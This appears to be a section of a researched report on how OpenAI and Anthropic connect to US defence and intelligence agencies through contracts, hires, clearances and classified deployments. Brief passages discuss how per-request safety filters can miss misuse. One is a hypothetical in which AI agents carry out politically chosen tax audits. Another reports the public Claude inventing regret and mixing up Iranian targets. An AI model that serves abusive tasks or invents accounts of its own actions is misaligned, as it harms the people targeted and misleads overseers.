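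OpenAI's denial does not rule out that the company accepted different wording with a similar effect, or supplied a more permissive model without any clause about refusals. The unredacted final contract would settle most of this. In March 2026 Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, made a similar point to The Intercept (2026) about the contract's surveillance terms: "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract."

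### OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command

OpenAI's agreement with US Cyber Command attracted almost no attention for five months, although according to Poulson it was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. When Poulson wrote about it in 2026, the only earlier discussion by a human that Poulson could find was a week-old LinkedIn post by Procure.FYI, a procurement analysis company.

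The $3.5 million prototype agreement was easy to miss. It was smaller than anything in the two daily notices that announced the better-known agreements, and prototype agreements were exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov. After the official record moved to another website in February 2026, people needed an account to see it. They also had to think of looking under Cyber Command, when most coverage was about Anthropic's dispute with the department.

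HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists Columbia, Maryland, as the place of work and shows that the agreement runs from 16 October 2025 to 15 October 2026. Cyber Command committed the full $3.5 million at the start. The record's entire description of the work is "AI PLATFORM TRAINING", which could mean teaching people to use a system or training a model. Teaching is likelier, because the record's service code, U012, belongs to the government's category for education and training. The record does not identify the platform, the trainees or the tasks they were learning to do.

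The Cyber Command entry is probably genuine, although people have planted false entries in these databases. The two fake OpenAI entries were subawards, which are records of payments from one contractor to another. Poulson had earlier found a supposed $1 billion subaward from the software company Palantir to itself, and reached the former contracting officer who had entered it. The Cyber Command entry is instead a direct award, and the officials listed as creating and approving it have Cyber Command email addresses. HigherGov's copy is not a second source, because it repeats the government's data.

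According to the record, Cyber Command's own offices awarded and funded the agreement, so this was not an NSA purchase. The two organizations share a leader and a base, Fort Meade in Maryland. Columbia is only a few miles from the base, so the location does not help to distinguish them. NSA staff could have attended the training or learned the methods from colleagues who did, and a procurement record would not show it.

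Poulson also asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to address any conflict of interest involving its board member Paul Nakasone, who once led both organisations. The company did not respond. The record lists the award as openly competed and contains no sign that Nakasone was involved.

### What the amounts show

The four 2025 agreements have ceilings, the most the department may spend, that total $800 million. The department obligated, or legally committed, just under $8 million, or 1% of that total. Breaking Defense pointed out the small initial sum when OpenAI won its award, but headlines used the larger figure. The databases, by contrast, can understate the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists the maximum value of Google's agreement as $1,999,998, and the $200 million figure appears only in the attached text of the announcement.

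HigherGov's copies of the Anthropic and xAI records date from August 2025, so they would not include any later payments. On the figures available, the little-known Cyber Command agreement committed 75% more money to OpenAI than the well-known "$200 million" agreement did.

Price is also a poor guide to how widely an agency uses a model. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), a new agreement in September 2026 removed the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved the charge for usage. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees, nearly as much as the department first committed to each developer in 2025. A company may accept such prices to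 win later sales, or because it values what it learns from officials. Either way, an agency could come to depend on a model that barely appears in the spending records.

The amount committed to a contract can reveal little about the work involved, as OpenAI's prototype agreement shows. In February 2026 the company and the department expanded the agreement to cover classified networks and arranged for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military units. By 31 March, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the agreement had been extended by a year and the money committed to it had risen by one dollar. Either the department was paying for the new work through another agreement that is not public, or OpenAI was providing it for almost nothing beyond the original $2 million.

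## Board seats, hires and security clearances

As that one-dollar increase suggests, spending records are a poor guide to ties formed through people. Companies usually announce their directors and advisers, though, and their job advertisements are public. The reason for an appointment is harder to establish. A former NSA director might join a company's board to help it win contracts, keep out foreign hackers or reassure investors, and the announcement would look much the same in each case.

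### Former officials on boards and councils

Paul Nakasone, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as the reason, saying he would help protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The announcement did not mention sales to the government. OpenAI's $200 million defence agreement followed a year later. The appointment is consistent with OpenAI preparing to sell to the military, but also with it needing more protection because it had become a valuable target for attackers.

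OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and can replace its directors at any time. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Nakasone, also had a vote on the company's board.

Nakasone also sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) set up to make recommendations to the full board. The committee has since gained more authority. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that its four members can halt the release of a system they find unsafe. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a milder power, to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The committee's proceedings are confidential, so Kolter would not say whether it had ever used this power, and outsiders do not know what Nakasone, a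 former NSA director, has argued for as a member.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the same committee while still working for the government. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian unit in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses the conflict of interest, but the government loses some of his expertise because evaluating frontier models had been part of his work at CAISI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the move neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by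 "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Anthropic took a different route and set up an advisory council in August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists its 11 first members. Three of them had held senior posts in the intelligence community:

- David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA.
- Dave Luber ran cybersecurity at the NSA and had been executive director of Cyber Command.
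- Christopher Fonzone was general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Another member, the former senator Roy Blunt, had served on the Senate's intelligence committee. Most of the others had worked on defence, nuclear security or foreign policy.

The council's stated job is to help Anthropic find government uses for its models, in fields including intelligence analysis, and to deepen the company's public-sector partnerships. It has no voting power. Its role is better evidence than Nakasone's board seat that a developer wanted intelligence agencies as customers, but it is weak evidence of influence. Although the council included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, the serving defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk about six months after the company announced the council.

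Richard Fontaine is also on the council, but his more important post at Anthropic is as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic says he has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, none of which is an intelligence agency.

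According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. Fontaine was one of four trustees in July 2026, when Anthropic announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined. The trustees own no shares in the company.

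OpenAI made its latest senior appointment of this kind in November 2026, when it hired Dan Driscoll as "senior counselor for national security modernization". Driscoll had been secretary of the Army until September. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left after months of tension with the defence secretary. OpenAI said he will mainly help American allies use AI, and will also explain to the company's own teams what national security institutions need. He could well help OpenAI win business in this role, but the announced duties do not point to any particular intelligence agency.

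| Person | Post | Formal power | Most recent sign that they still serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI's boards and safety committee | Votes on both boards; helps decide whether to delay a model | Board: November 2026; committee: June 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee | Same committee power; no vote on the company's board | Appointed September 2026 |
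| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | One of four who elect most directors | July 2026 |
| David Cohen | Anthropic's advisory council | Advice only | November 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | OpenAI's staff | Advice only | Appointed November 2026 |

*12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026) is the source for Nakasone's committee seat in June. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the November confirmations for Nakasone and Cohen.

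### Moves from companies into government

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, forming a new unit called Detachment 201. Joint Base San Antonio named them as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. They serve part-time as senior advisers. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help on "broader conceptual things like talent management".

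The direct tie to OpenAI has since weakened, at least by job title. When the Army swore in three more executives in June 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* described Weil as OpenAI's *former* chief product officer. Driscoll administered the oath to the new group, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Five months later, Driscoll was working for OpenAI. The unit belongs to the Army and its published tasks are not intelligence work, so membership is weak evidence of a tie to an intelligence agency. But membership does give the executives contacts among senior officers and an early view of what the Army wants to buy.

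In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Accounts differ on what happened next. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cited reports that Burns lost the job after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic and that he was asked to resign. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An official told her only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

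The Post's explanation is plausible, because the defence secretary had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. If it is right, Burns lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic, and an outsider would have been wrong to take his appointment as a sign of closeness between the company and the government. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science rather than from a developer. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios reported, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director.

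### What research on such moves has measured

In *The value of the revolving door* (2014), the economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser tested whether investors think this kind of movement is worth money. They collected the announcements of all Senate-confirmed appointees to the Defense Department under six administrations, and the appointees' links to companies. They then compared each company's share price around the announcement with the price they would expect from the market as a whole. If a share normally moves in step with the market but gains 2% on a day when the market gains 1%, the extra percentage point is an "abnormal return".

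Luechinger and Moser found positive abnormal returns when someone from a company was appointed to a post at the department and when a company hired a former official. The effect was larger for top government posts and for appointments that investors had not expected. The share prices of close competitors showed no such effect, so an industry-wide rise is unlikely to explain the returns.

However, a share price reflects what investors expect, and they may interpret a hire differently. They may think the official will do the company favours or knows how the department buys things, or they may take the hire as a sign that the company is seeking defence work. The method also couldn't be used for OpenAI when Nakasone joined its board, because the company had no share price.

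The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has counted former defence officials who work for contractors. For a 2008 report, it matched defence personnel records with tax data and found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen. GAO did not look for broken rules or report whether any of these people had changed a decision. In 2021, it reported that 14 of the largest contractors had employed 1,718 such officials in 2019.

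The newer figure averages about 120 former officials per company. Most of these companies would employ former officials even if they did not also supply an intelligence agency, so a handful at a frontier developer is what one would expect of any firm that sells to the military. Showing influence would require evidence that tax records and share prices do not contain, such as a decision that an agency changed after a former colleague called.

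### How security clearances work

People cannot apply for an American security clearance on their own. A government agency, or a company already approved for classified work, has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information.

1. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, money, drugs and criminal record.
2. Investigators, most of them working for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers and interview people who know the candidate.
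3. Officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. Foreign influence and debt are two common grounds for refusal.
4. If they approve, the candidate signs a secrecy agreement and may see information up to a given level, usually secret or top secret, but only where the job requires it.

Access to information about intelligence sources and methods, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), needs a further approval. The CIA and the NSA also give polygraph tests to their staff and many of their contractors. A requirement for a secret clearance is weak evidence of intelligence work, because around 4 million people hold clearances and the secret level is common throughout the military. A requirement for SCI access suggests work with intelligence material, though much of that material belongs to ordinary military units. A polygraph requirement narrows the likely customers to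 a few agencies.

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work. It cannot apply on its own initiative; an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for a particular piece of classified work. The company signs a security agreement with the government, and its top manager and security officers must get personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors can stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified matters, so a board seat does not show that a director currently has access to classified information.

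The government also examines who owns the company. The company has to fill in a standard form disclosing foreign owners of 5% or more of its voting shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and significant foreign income. If officials see a risk, they can require protective measures. These range from a board resolution that excludes the foreign owner from classified matters to an arrangement in which cleared American citizens take over all the owner's votes. This review matters for frontier developers because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all raised money from funds owned by Gulf states. The public seldom sees what a company disclosed or what officials required in response.

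Federal rules forbid companies from using their facility clearances in advertising, except in job advertisements that ask for cleared staff. This exception is one reason recruitment pages are a useful source on classified work.

The secrecy agreement binds people who sign it for life unless the government releases them. People with SCI access also promise to submit any writing that might touch on SCI for official review before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book that former CIA officer Frank Snepp had published without review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed any secrets.

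Former officials are still bound by these secrecy duties after they join the companies. Nakasone may know of a classified threat that affects whether a model is safe to release, but he cannot describe it to other committee members unless they have the right clearance and a need to know. An engineer with a clearance who sees an agency misuse a model is under the same restriction when talking to colleagues, and has few lawful ways to report the misuse.

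### Clearance requirements in job advertisements

Companies advertise two main kinds of jobs that require a security clearance. Some employees install or run the company's models for the government, and need clearance because they may see the customer's secrets. Others protect the company itself, and may need clearance to receive classified warnings about foreign spies. Only advertisements for the first kind of job are direct evidence of classified sales.

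Three security vacancies described on 23 November 2026 in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, all belong to the second kind:

| Company | Role | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior global security investigator | Finds insiders and outside attackers; checks suppliers |
| Anthropic | Threat-intelligence engineer | Tracks hacking groups that target AI developers |
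| Anthropic | Internal-risk investigator | Conducts sensitive interviews |

The article was about insider threats, so the lack of delivery jobs on its list doesn't show how many the companies were advertising.

OpenAI's advertisement requires a US government clearance and at least eight years' experience, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 the company sought an ordinary "insider risk investigator" with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. The investigator now has to work with law enforcement where necessary.

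A known defence contract explains most of the clearance requirement, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. Every company with a facility clearance must run a programme to detect insider threats, and the senior official in charge of it must hold a clearance. A company that works only for the Army would need a cleared official just as much as one that works for the CIA.

Delivery jobs can be more revealing, particularly if the advertisement names a workplace or requires SCI access or a polygraph. Even then, the employer may only be hoping to win the work. Companies recruit before a contract starts because clearing someone new can take many months, and an advertisement can stay online after the company's plans change. Ordinary sales jobs also need careful reading. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, leads Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies, according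 to *Advisory Board*, a page from CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre. His role is good evidence that Anthropic wants civilian government customers, but it has little bearing on whether the company supplies spy agencies.

### OpenAI's engineers in military units

The best public evidence of developers' staff working alongside officials is a clause in OpenAI's amended defence agreement of 27 February 2026, which The Intercept obtained. The clause provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use OpenAI's AI system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", and the clause lists combatant commands, service components and theatre components as examples. Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The components are the parts of the armed services that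 work under them.

The clause names combatant commands as a category, so it covers Cyber Command. It does not mention the NSA or any other intelligence agency, but its examples follow the phrase "including, but not limited to", so it does not rule them out. OpenAI's assurance a few days later that agencies like the NSA would not use its services is a stronger reason to think that its engineers were not going to those agencies. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, have reportedly worked directly with NSA staff.

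The clause permits such postings but does not show how many engineers, if any, OpenAI has sent, where they went or how long they stayed. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her description goes further than the clause, which is about helping staff install and use a product. Suppliers of complicated software also do this for private customers. Anthropic is spending $100 million on training 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers", with the first groups coming from firms such as Accenture and Deloitte.

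An engineer working inside a command creates a closer tie than a software licence does, because the engineer learns what the unit wants from the next version. The company may also learn how officials use its model, although secrecy rules limit what the engineer can tell uncleared colleagues at headquarters.

### Protection against foreign spies

Frontier developers may have made many of these hires to protect themselves from foreign spies rather than to sell to intelligence agencies. They have secrets that foreign governments want, and the people who know most about foreign spies have usually worked for the CIA, the FBI or the NSA.

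The Financial Times set out this case in November 2026. According to Constantin, it reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so its account of their motives probably reflects how the companies see themselves. One hire on the public record is Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025.

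The threat is real enough to justify such hires. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* summarised security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

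Recruitment figures fit the same explanation. Ma cites data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the workforce, on hires for counterintelligence work, which means protecting an organisation against spies:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Nvidia, which makes chips and is not a frontier developer, hired 16 people for this work in the same year. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan. Companies with valuable secrets evidently make such hires whatever their relations with American agencies, so the hires are weak evidence of a secret sale. The figures also count jobs by function, so they do not show how many of the new staff came from an intelligence agency, and they do not account for the companies'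 overall growth.

This explanation fits Mahairas and the investigators very well, and it fits OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing Nakasone. It does not fit Anthropic's advisory council, whose announced purpose was to find government uses for the company's models, or Driscoll's job of helping allies adopt AI.

A company that protects itself against spies still has ties to intelligence agencies, because its security staff rely on the agencies' warnings. The company can also use the team that looks for foreign agents to find employees who talk to reporters. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks.

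## Models on classified networks

Some of OpenAI's engineers need clearances because the military wants the company's models on classified networks, which most of their colleagues cannot access. Companies and officials often announce such deployments, so this tie is one of the easiest to detect. It is much harder for outsiders to learn how officials use the models, and sometimes the developer does not know either.

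### How a model gets onto a classified network

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the public internet, so any model its users work with has to run on computers inside the network. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which the government usually rents from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company builds separate data centres for secret work and staffs them with people who hold security clearances.

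The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, sorts cloud systems into "impact levels", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and the department uses "Level 7" for more highly classified systems.

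Even on an approved cloud, a senior official must grant an "authority to operate" to the particular system that will run the model, after reviewing its security tests and accepting the remaining risks. Technicians then scan the model's files and copy them onto the network from a disk or through a guarded link. Each new version must be scanned and copied in the same way and usually goes through part of the review again, so a classified copy can fall behind the public one. Any safety filter that runs inside the network goes through the same process and can also fall behind.

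The logs record what users asked and what the model answered. They are as secret as the material in them and normally stay on the network. A developer's employees can read them only with the right clearance, a need to know and the government's permission. The team that monitors a company's public service for misuse would normally see none of this traffic.

### GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified service

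Much of the military's everyday chatbot use takes place on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, followed in August 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI and defence officials told Nextgov they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* reports that ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok are approved for Level 5, and that more than 1.7 million people have used the portal.

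Even at this lower level, OpenAI and the department needed about six months to get ChatGPT ready. A former defence official who had worked on such preparations told Nextgov they were "arduous". Staff have to find the computing power, keep track of each user's permissions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds the system, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

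The NSA routinely examines developers' products to protect military networks. A report that NSA staff had spent weeks examining a ChatGPT system would be weak evidence that the NSA was a customer, because the agency would also examine a tool meant for Army clerks.

### From Claude to the agreements of 2026

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Claude ran inside Palantir's data-analysis software on Amazon's computers, in an environment approved for Level 6. Palantir had a closer relationship with the users than Anthropic did. Anthropic later said, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024". If so, some work for the military began five months before the announcement, though Anthropic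 did not say whether that work was on a classified network.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The company said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using the models, and that they refused less often when users gave them classified material. This made a low refusal rate a selling point for Claude Gov, though it caused a dispute when it appeared in OpenAI's contract papers. The two Anthropic announcements are better evidence of an intelligence tie than a typical defence contract, because Anthropic offered the first product to intelligence agencies by name and said that top-level national security agencies were already using the second, Claude Gov.

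OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the department's terms. It published a description of the agreement the next day. Over the weekend, current and former employees criticised the deal on social media and an unusually large number of people uninstalled the ChatGPT app, according to The Information. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra contract language on surveillance.

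Soon after the deal was signed, Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov was still the only model running on classified networks and that OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. This seems to conflict with the approval Microsoft's cloud service won in 2025 to run OpenAI's models at the highest classification level. Perhaps no agency was using that service, or Mowshowitz was counting only models that developers supplied under their own defence agreements.

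In May the department announced a larger group of agreements for Levels 6 and 7. The official notice, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, lists eight companies: SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Press counts were lower, with six in the Washington Examiner's headline and seven in Federal News Network's list. The latter omitted Oracle, so the department may have added it later. The eight include both companies that train models and companies that supply the chips and data centres to run them.

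The notice describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives "intelligence" as one of three broad fields, alongside warfighting and office work. It does not name any agency that will use the models. Its list of eight names does not cover every developer with models in secret government work. It omits Anthropic, which had the longest record of such work. The military had been using Claude in the war with Iran that spring, and the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

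### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract. Its public promises, which it calls "red lines", are broader than the wording in those excerpts:

| OpenAI's public promise | What the published contract wording covers |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No *intentional* domestic surveillance of Americans; the department understands this to bar *deliberate* tracking, including with purchased data |
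| No directing of autonomous weapons | No *independent* direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same rules already require a human's approval |
| No use by the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No wording published |

Outside these limits, the department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance lawful. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But the published excerpts give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. The surveillance clause also relies on "applicable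 DoD directives", which the department writes itself.

In addition to the contract, OpenAI relies on safety filters that it runs on a cloud-only service, which rules out drones and other devices in the field. It will also have cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It also says it is not supplying models without safety training or with their "guardrails off".

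### Reasons to trust the terms and reasons to doubt them

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who works on safety, defended the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on his personal blog, Windows on Theory. He thought critics were focusing too much on the legal wording and too little on how OpenAI would carry out the agreement. He argued that because mass surveillance takes an enormous number of requests, the safeguards can prevent it even if they miss some. He also said OpenAI would start with the least risky uses, and was glad it would not begin with the intelligence agencies, whose work is the most sensitive.

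Barak's support was qualified. He wrote that it was "too soon to declare victory" and that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. He also described a hypothetical case in which AI agents replace the staff of the US tax authority and a political leader has them audit opponents. Each agent might be unable to tell that its target was picked for political reasons. This example counts against relying on filters that read one request at a time, because an improper request can look exactly like a proper one.

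Former officials raised different objections in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. One who had worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". When an agency collects foreigners' messages in bulk, it also picks up Americans' messages, and the government treats that collection as incidental and lawful. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel and under secretary, doubted that the department would call it "surveillance" if a model built files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but readers can check his argument against the published wording.

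Carson also did not believe that the contract contained the restriction on the NSA, since it would keep OpenAI's tools from the analysts who most needed them during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, argued that a real restriction would be in the contract, not in a social media post. The published amendment partly supports their doubts, because the two new clauses OpenAI quoted are both about domestic surveillance, and OpenAI reported separately that the department had "affirmed" the point about the NSA.

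OpenAI also damaged its own credibility. Its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, told a user on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercially available data on a large scale. In fact, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. Mulligan may have been mistaken, but this was one of the practices the contract was supposed to prevent.

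The terms probably constrain bulk domestic surveillance through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's staff publicly pushed for them, and researchers with security clearances who saw large-scale abuse could press the company to use its right to leave. The terms offer much less protection against smaller abuses or anything the department's lawyers have approved.

### Whether the NSA assurance still holds

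OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn its assurance about the NSA, which was still on its page in July 2026. Barak wrote that the company's leaders had promised to announce any change, and they do not seem to have announced one. In September a spokesman restated the three red lines to The Intercept without mentioning intelligence agencies. This omission was not a retraction, because the assurance about the NSA was never one of the three.

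Outsiders could easily miss a change, however. On its website OpenAI said that work for those agencies would need "a new agreement". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that it would need only "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, as Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported. The government has released earlier modifications with whole sections blacked out. OpenAI signed another agreement in the spring, for Levels 6 and 7, but its text is not public. Mulligan wrote in March that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place".

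The assurance also leaves several routes open:

- It covers the Department of Defense's intelligence agencies, so it does not apply to the CIA, and it may not apply to the intelligence staffs of military commands.
- An agency could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud instead.
- The NSA's employees belong to the department, and the defence secretary's letter introducing GenAI.mil expected "every member of the department to log in", according to the Air Force's Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.
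- The NSA could test a model for hacking ability without becoming a customer.

The assurance also does not cover foreign agencies. In April 2026 OpenAI began briefing the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that they could apply to use its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) does not name the agencies that attended, but in all four countries the national cybersecurity centre is part of the local equivalent of the NSA.

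The NSA's deputy director made clear in August that the agency also wants the models. By then, according to Defense One, a presidential directive required intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

Read narrowly, the assurance means that the NSA does not use the classified service OpenAI agreed to supply in February. This was probably true at least until the summer, because OpenAI had promised to announce a change and a leak would have embarrassed it badly. The broader claim that nobody at the NSA uses an OpenAI model for anything is now more likely false than true, because the agency very much wants the models and has many ways to get access to them.

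### What a developer can see after deployment

On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 children and adults, according to The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Bloomberg News later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the school strike, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

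Amodei also said that the strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. The Next Web (2026) found the two statements difficult to reconcile, since someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know whether that use broke a rule. Amodei may have been relying on the military's general practice of having a person approve each strike, rather than on particular knowledge of Minab. Even if a person did approve the strike, that person may have accepted a model's suggestion without checking the target.

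His ignorance is plausible, because Claude reached the military through Palantir's software and any logs would be classified. A company in that position also has a commercial reason not to ask, since questions can cause trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, a Palantir executive took an inquiry about Claude's role as a sign of disapproval and passed the details to the Pentagon. Anthropic said that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, and that its talks with industry partners had been routine and technical.

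Anthropic's other claims about military use depend on the same limited information. In February it said that its two exceptions, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had not affected a single government mission "to the best of our knowledge". If the company does not normally learn about individual missions, it may not know whether the exceptions affected any.

Asking the model does not help either. The New Republic's article describes Claude expressing regret for helping to select targets in Iran and then mixing up the targets. The public version of Claude has no access to the classified version's logs, so it can only repeat or embellish information from news reports and the user's questions.

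OpenAI's arrangement should let it see more, because the company runs its own filters and has security-cleared staff nearby. How much more is uncertain, since the government redacted the contract's section on "System Oversight". Barak's argument about scale also fails for a case like Minab, because a single strike might involve only a few requests. Even if OpenAI saw a misuse, it might not be able to stop it. Altman told employees in March that the defence secretary would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

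The department is much better placed to find out what happened at Minab, but it had not released its investigation by June. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel money until he releases the investigation.

### What a deployment announcement is worth as evidence

A joint or official announcement that a developer's model is going onto a classified network is very strong evidence of a tie between the developer and the department. Neither side has much reason to invent a tie, and the other could deny a false claim the same day. The announcement is far weaker evidence about who will use the model. The department could have published its May notice whether it expected NSA analysts or Army supply officers to use the models, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1.

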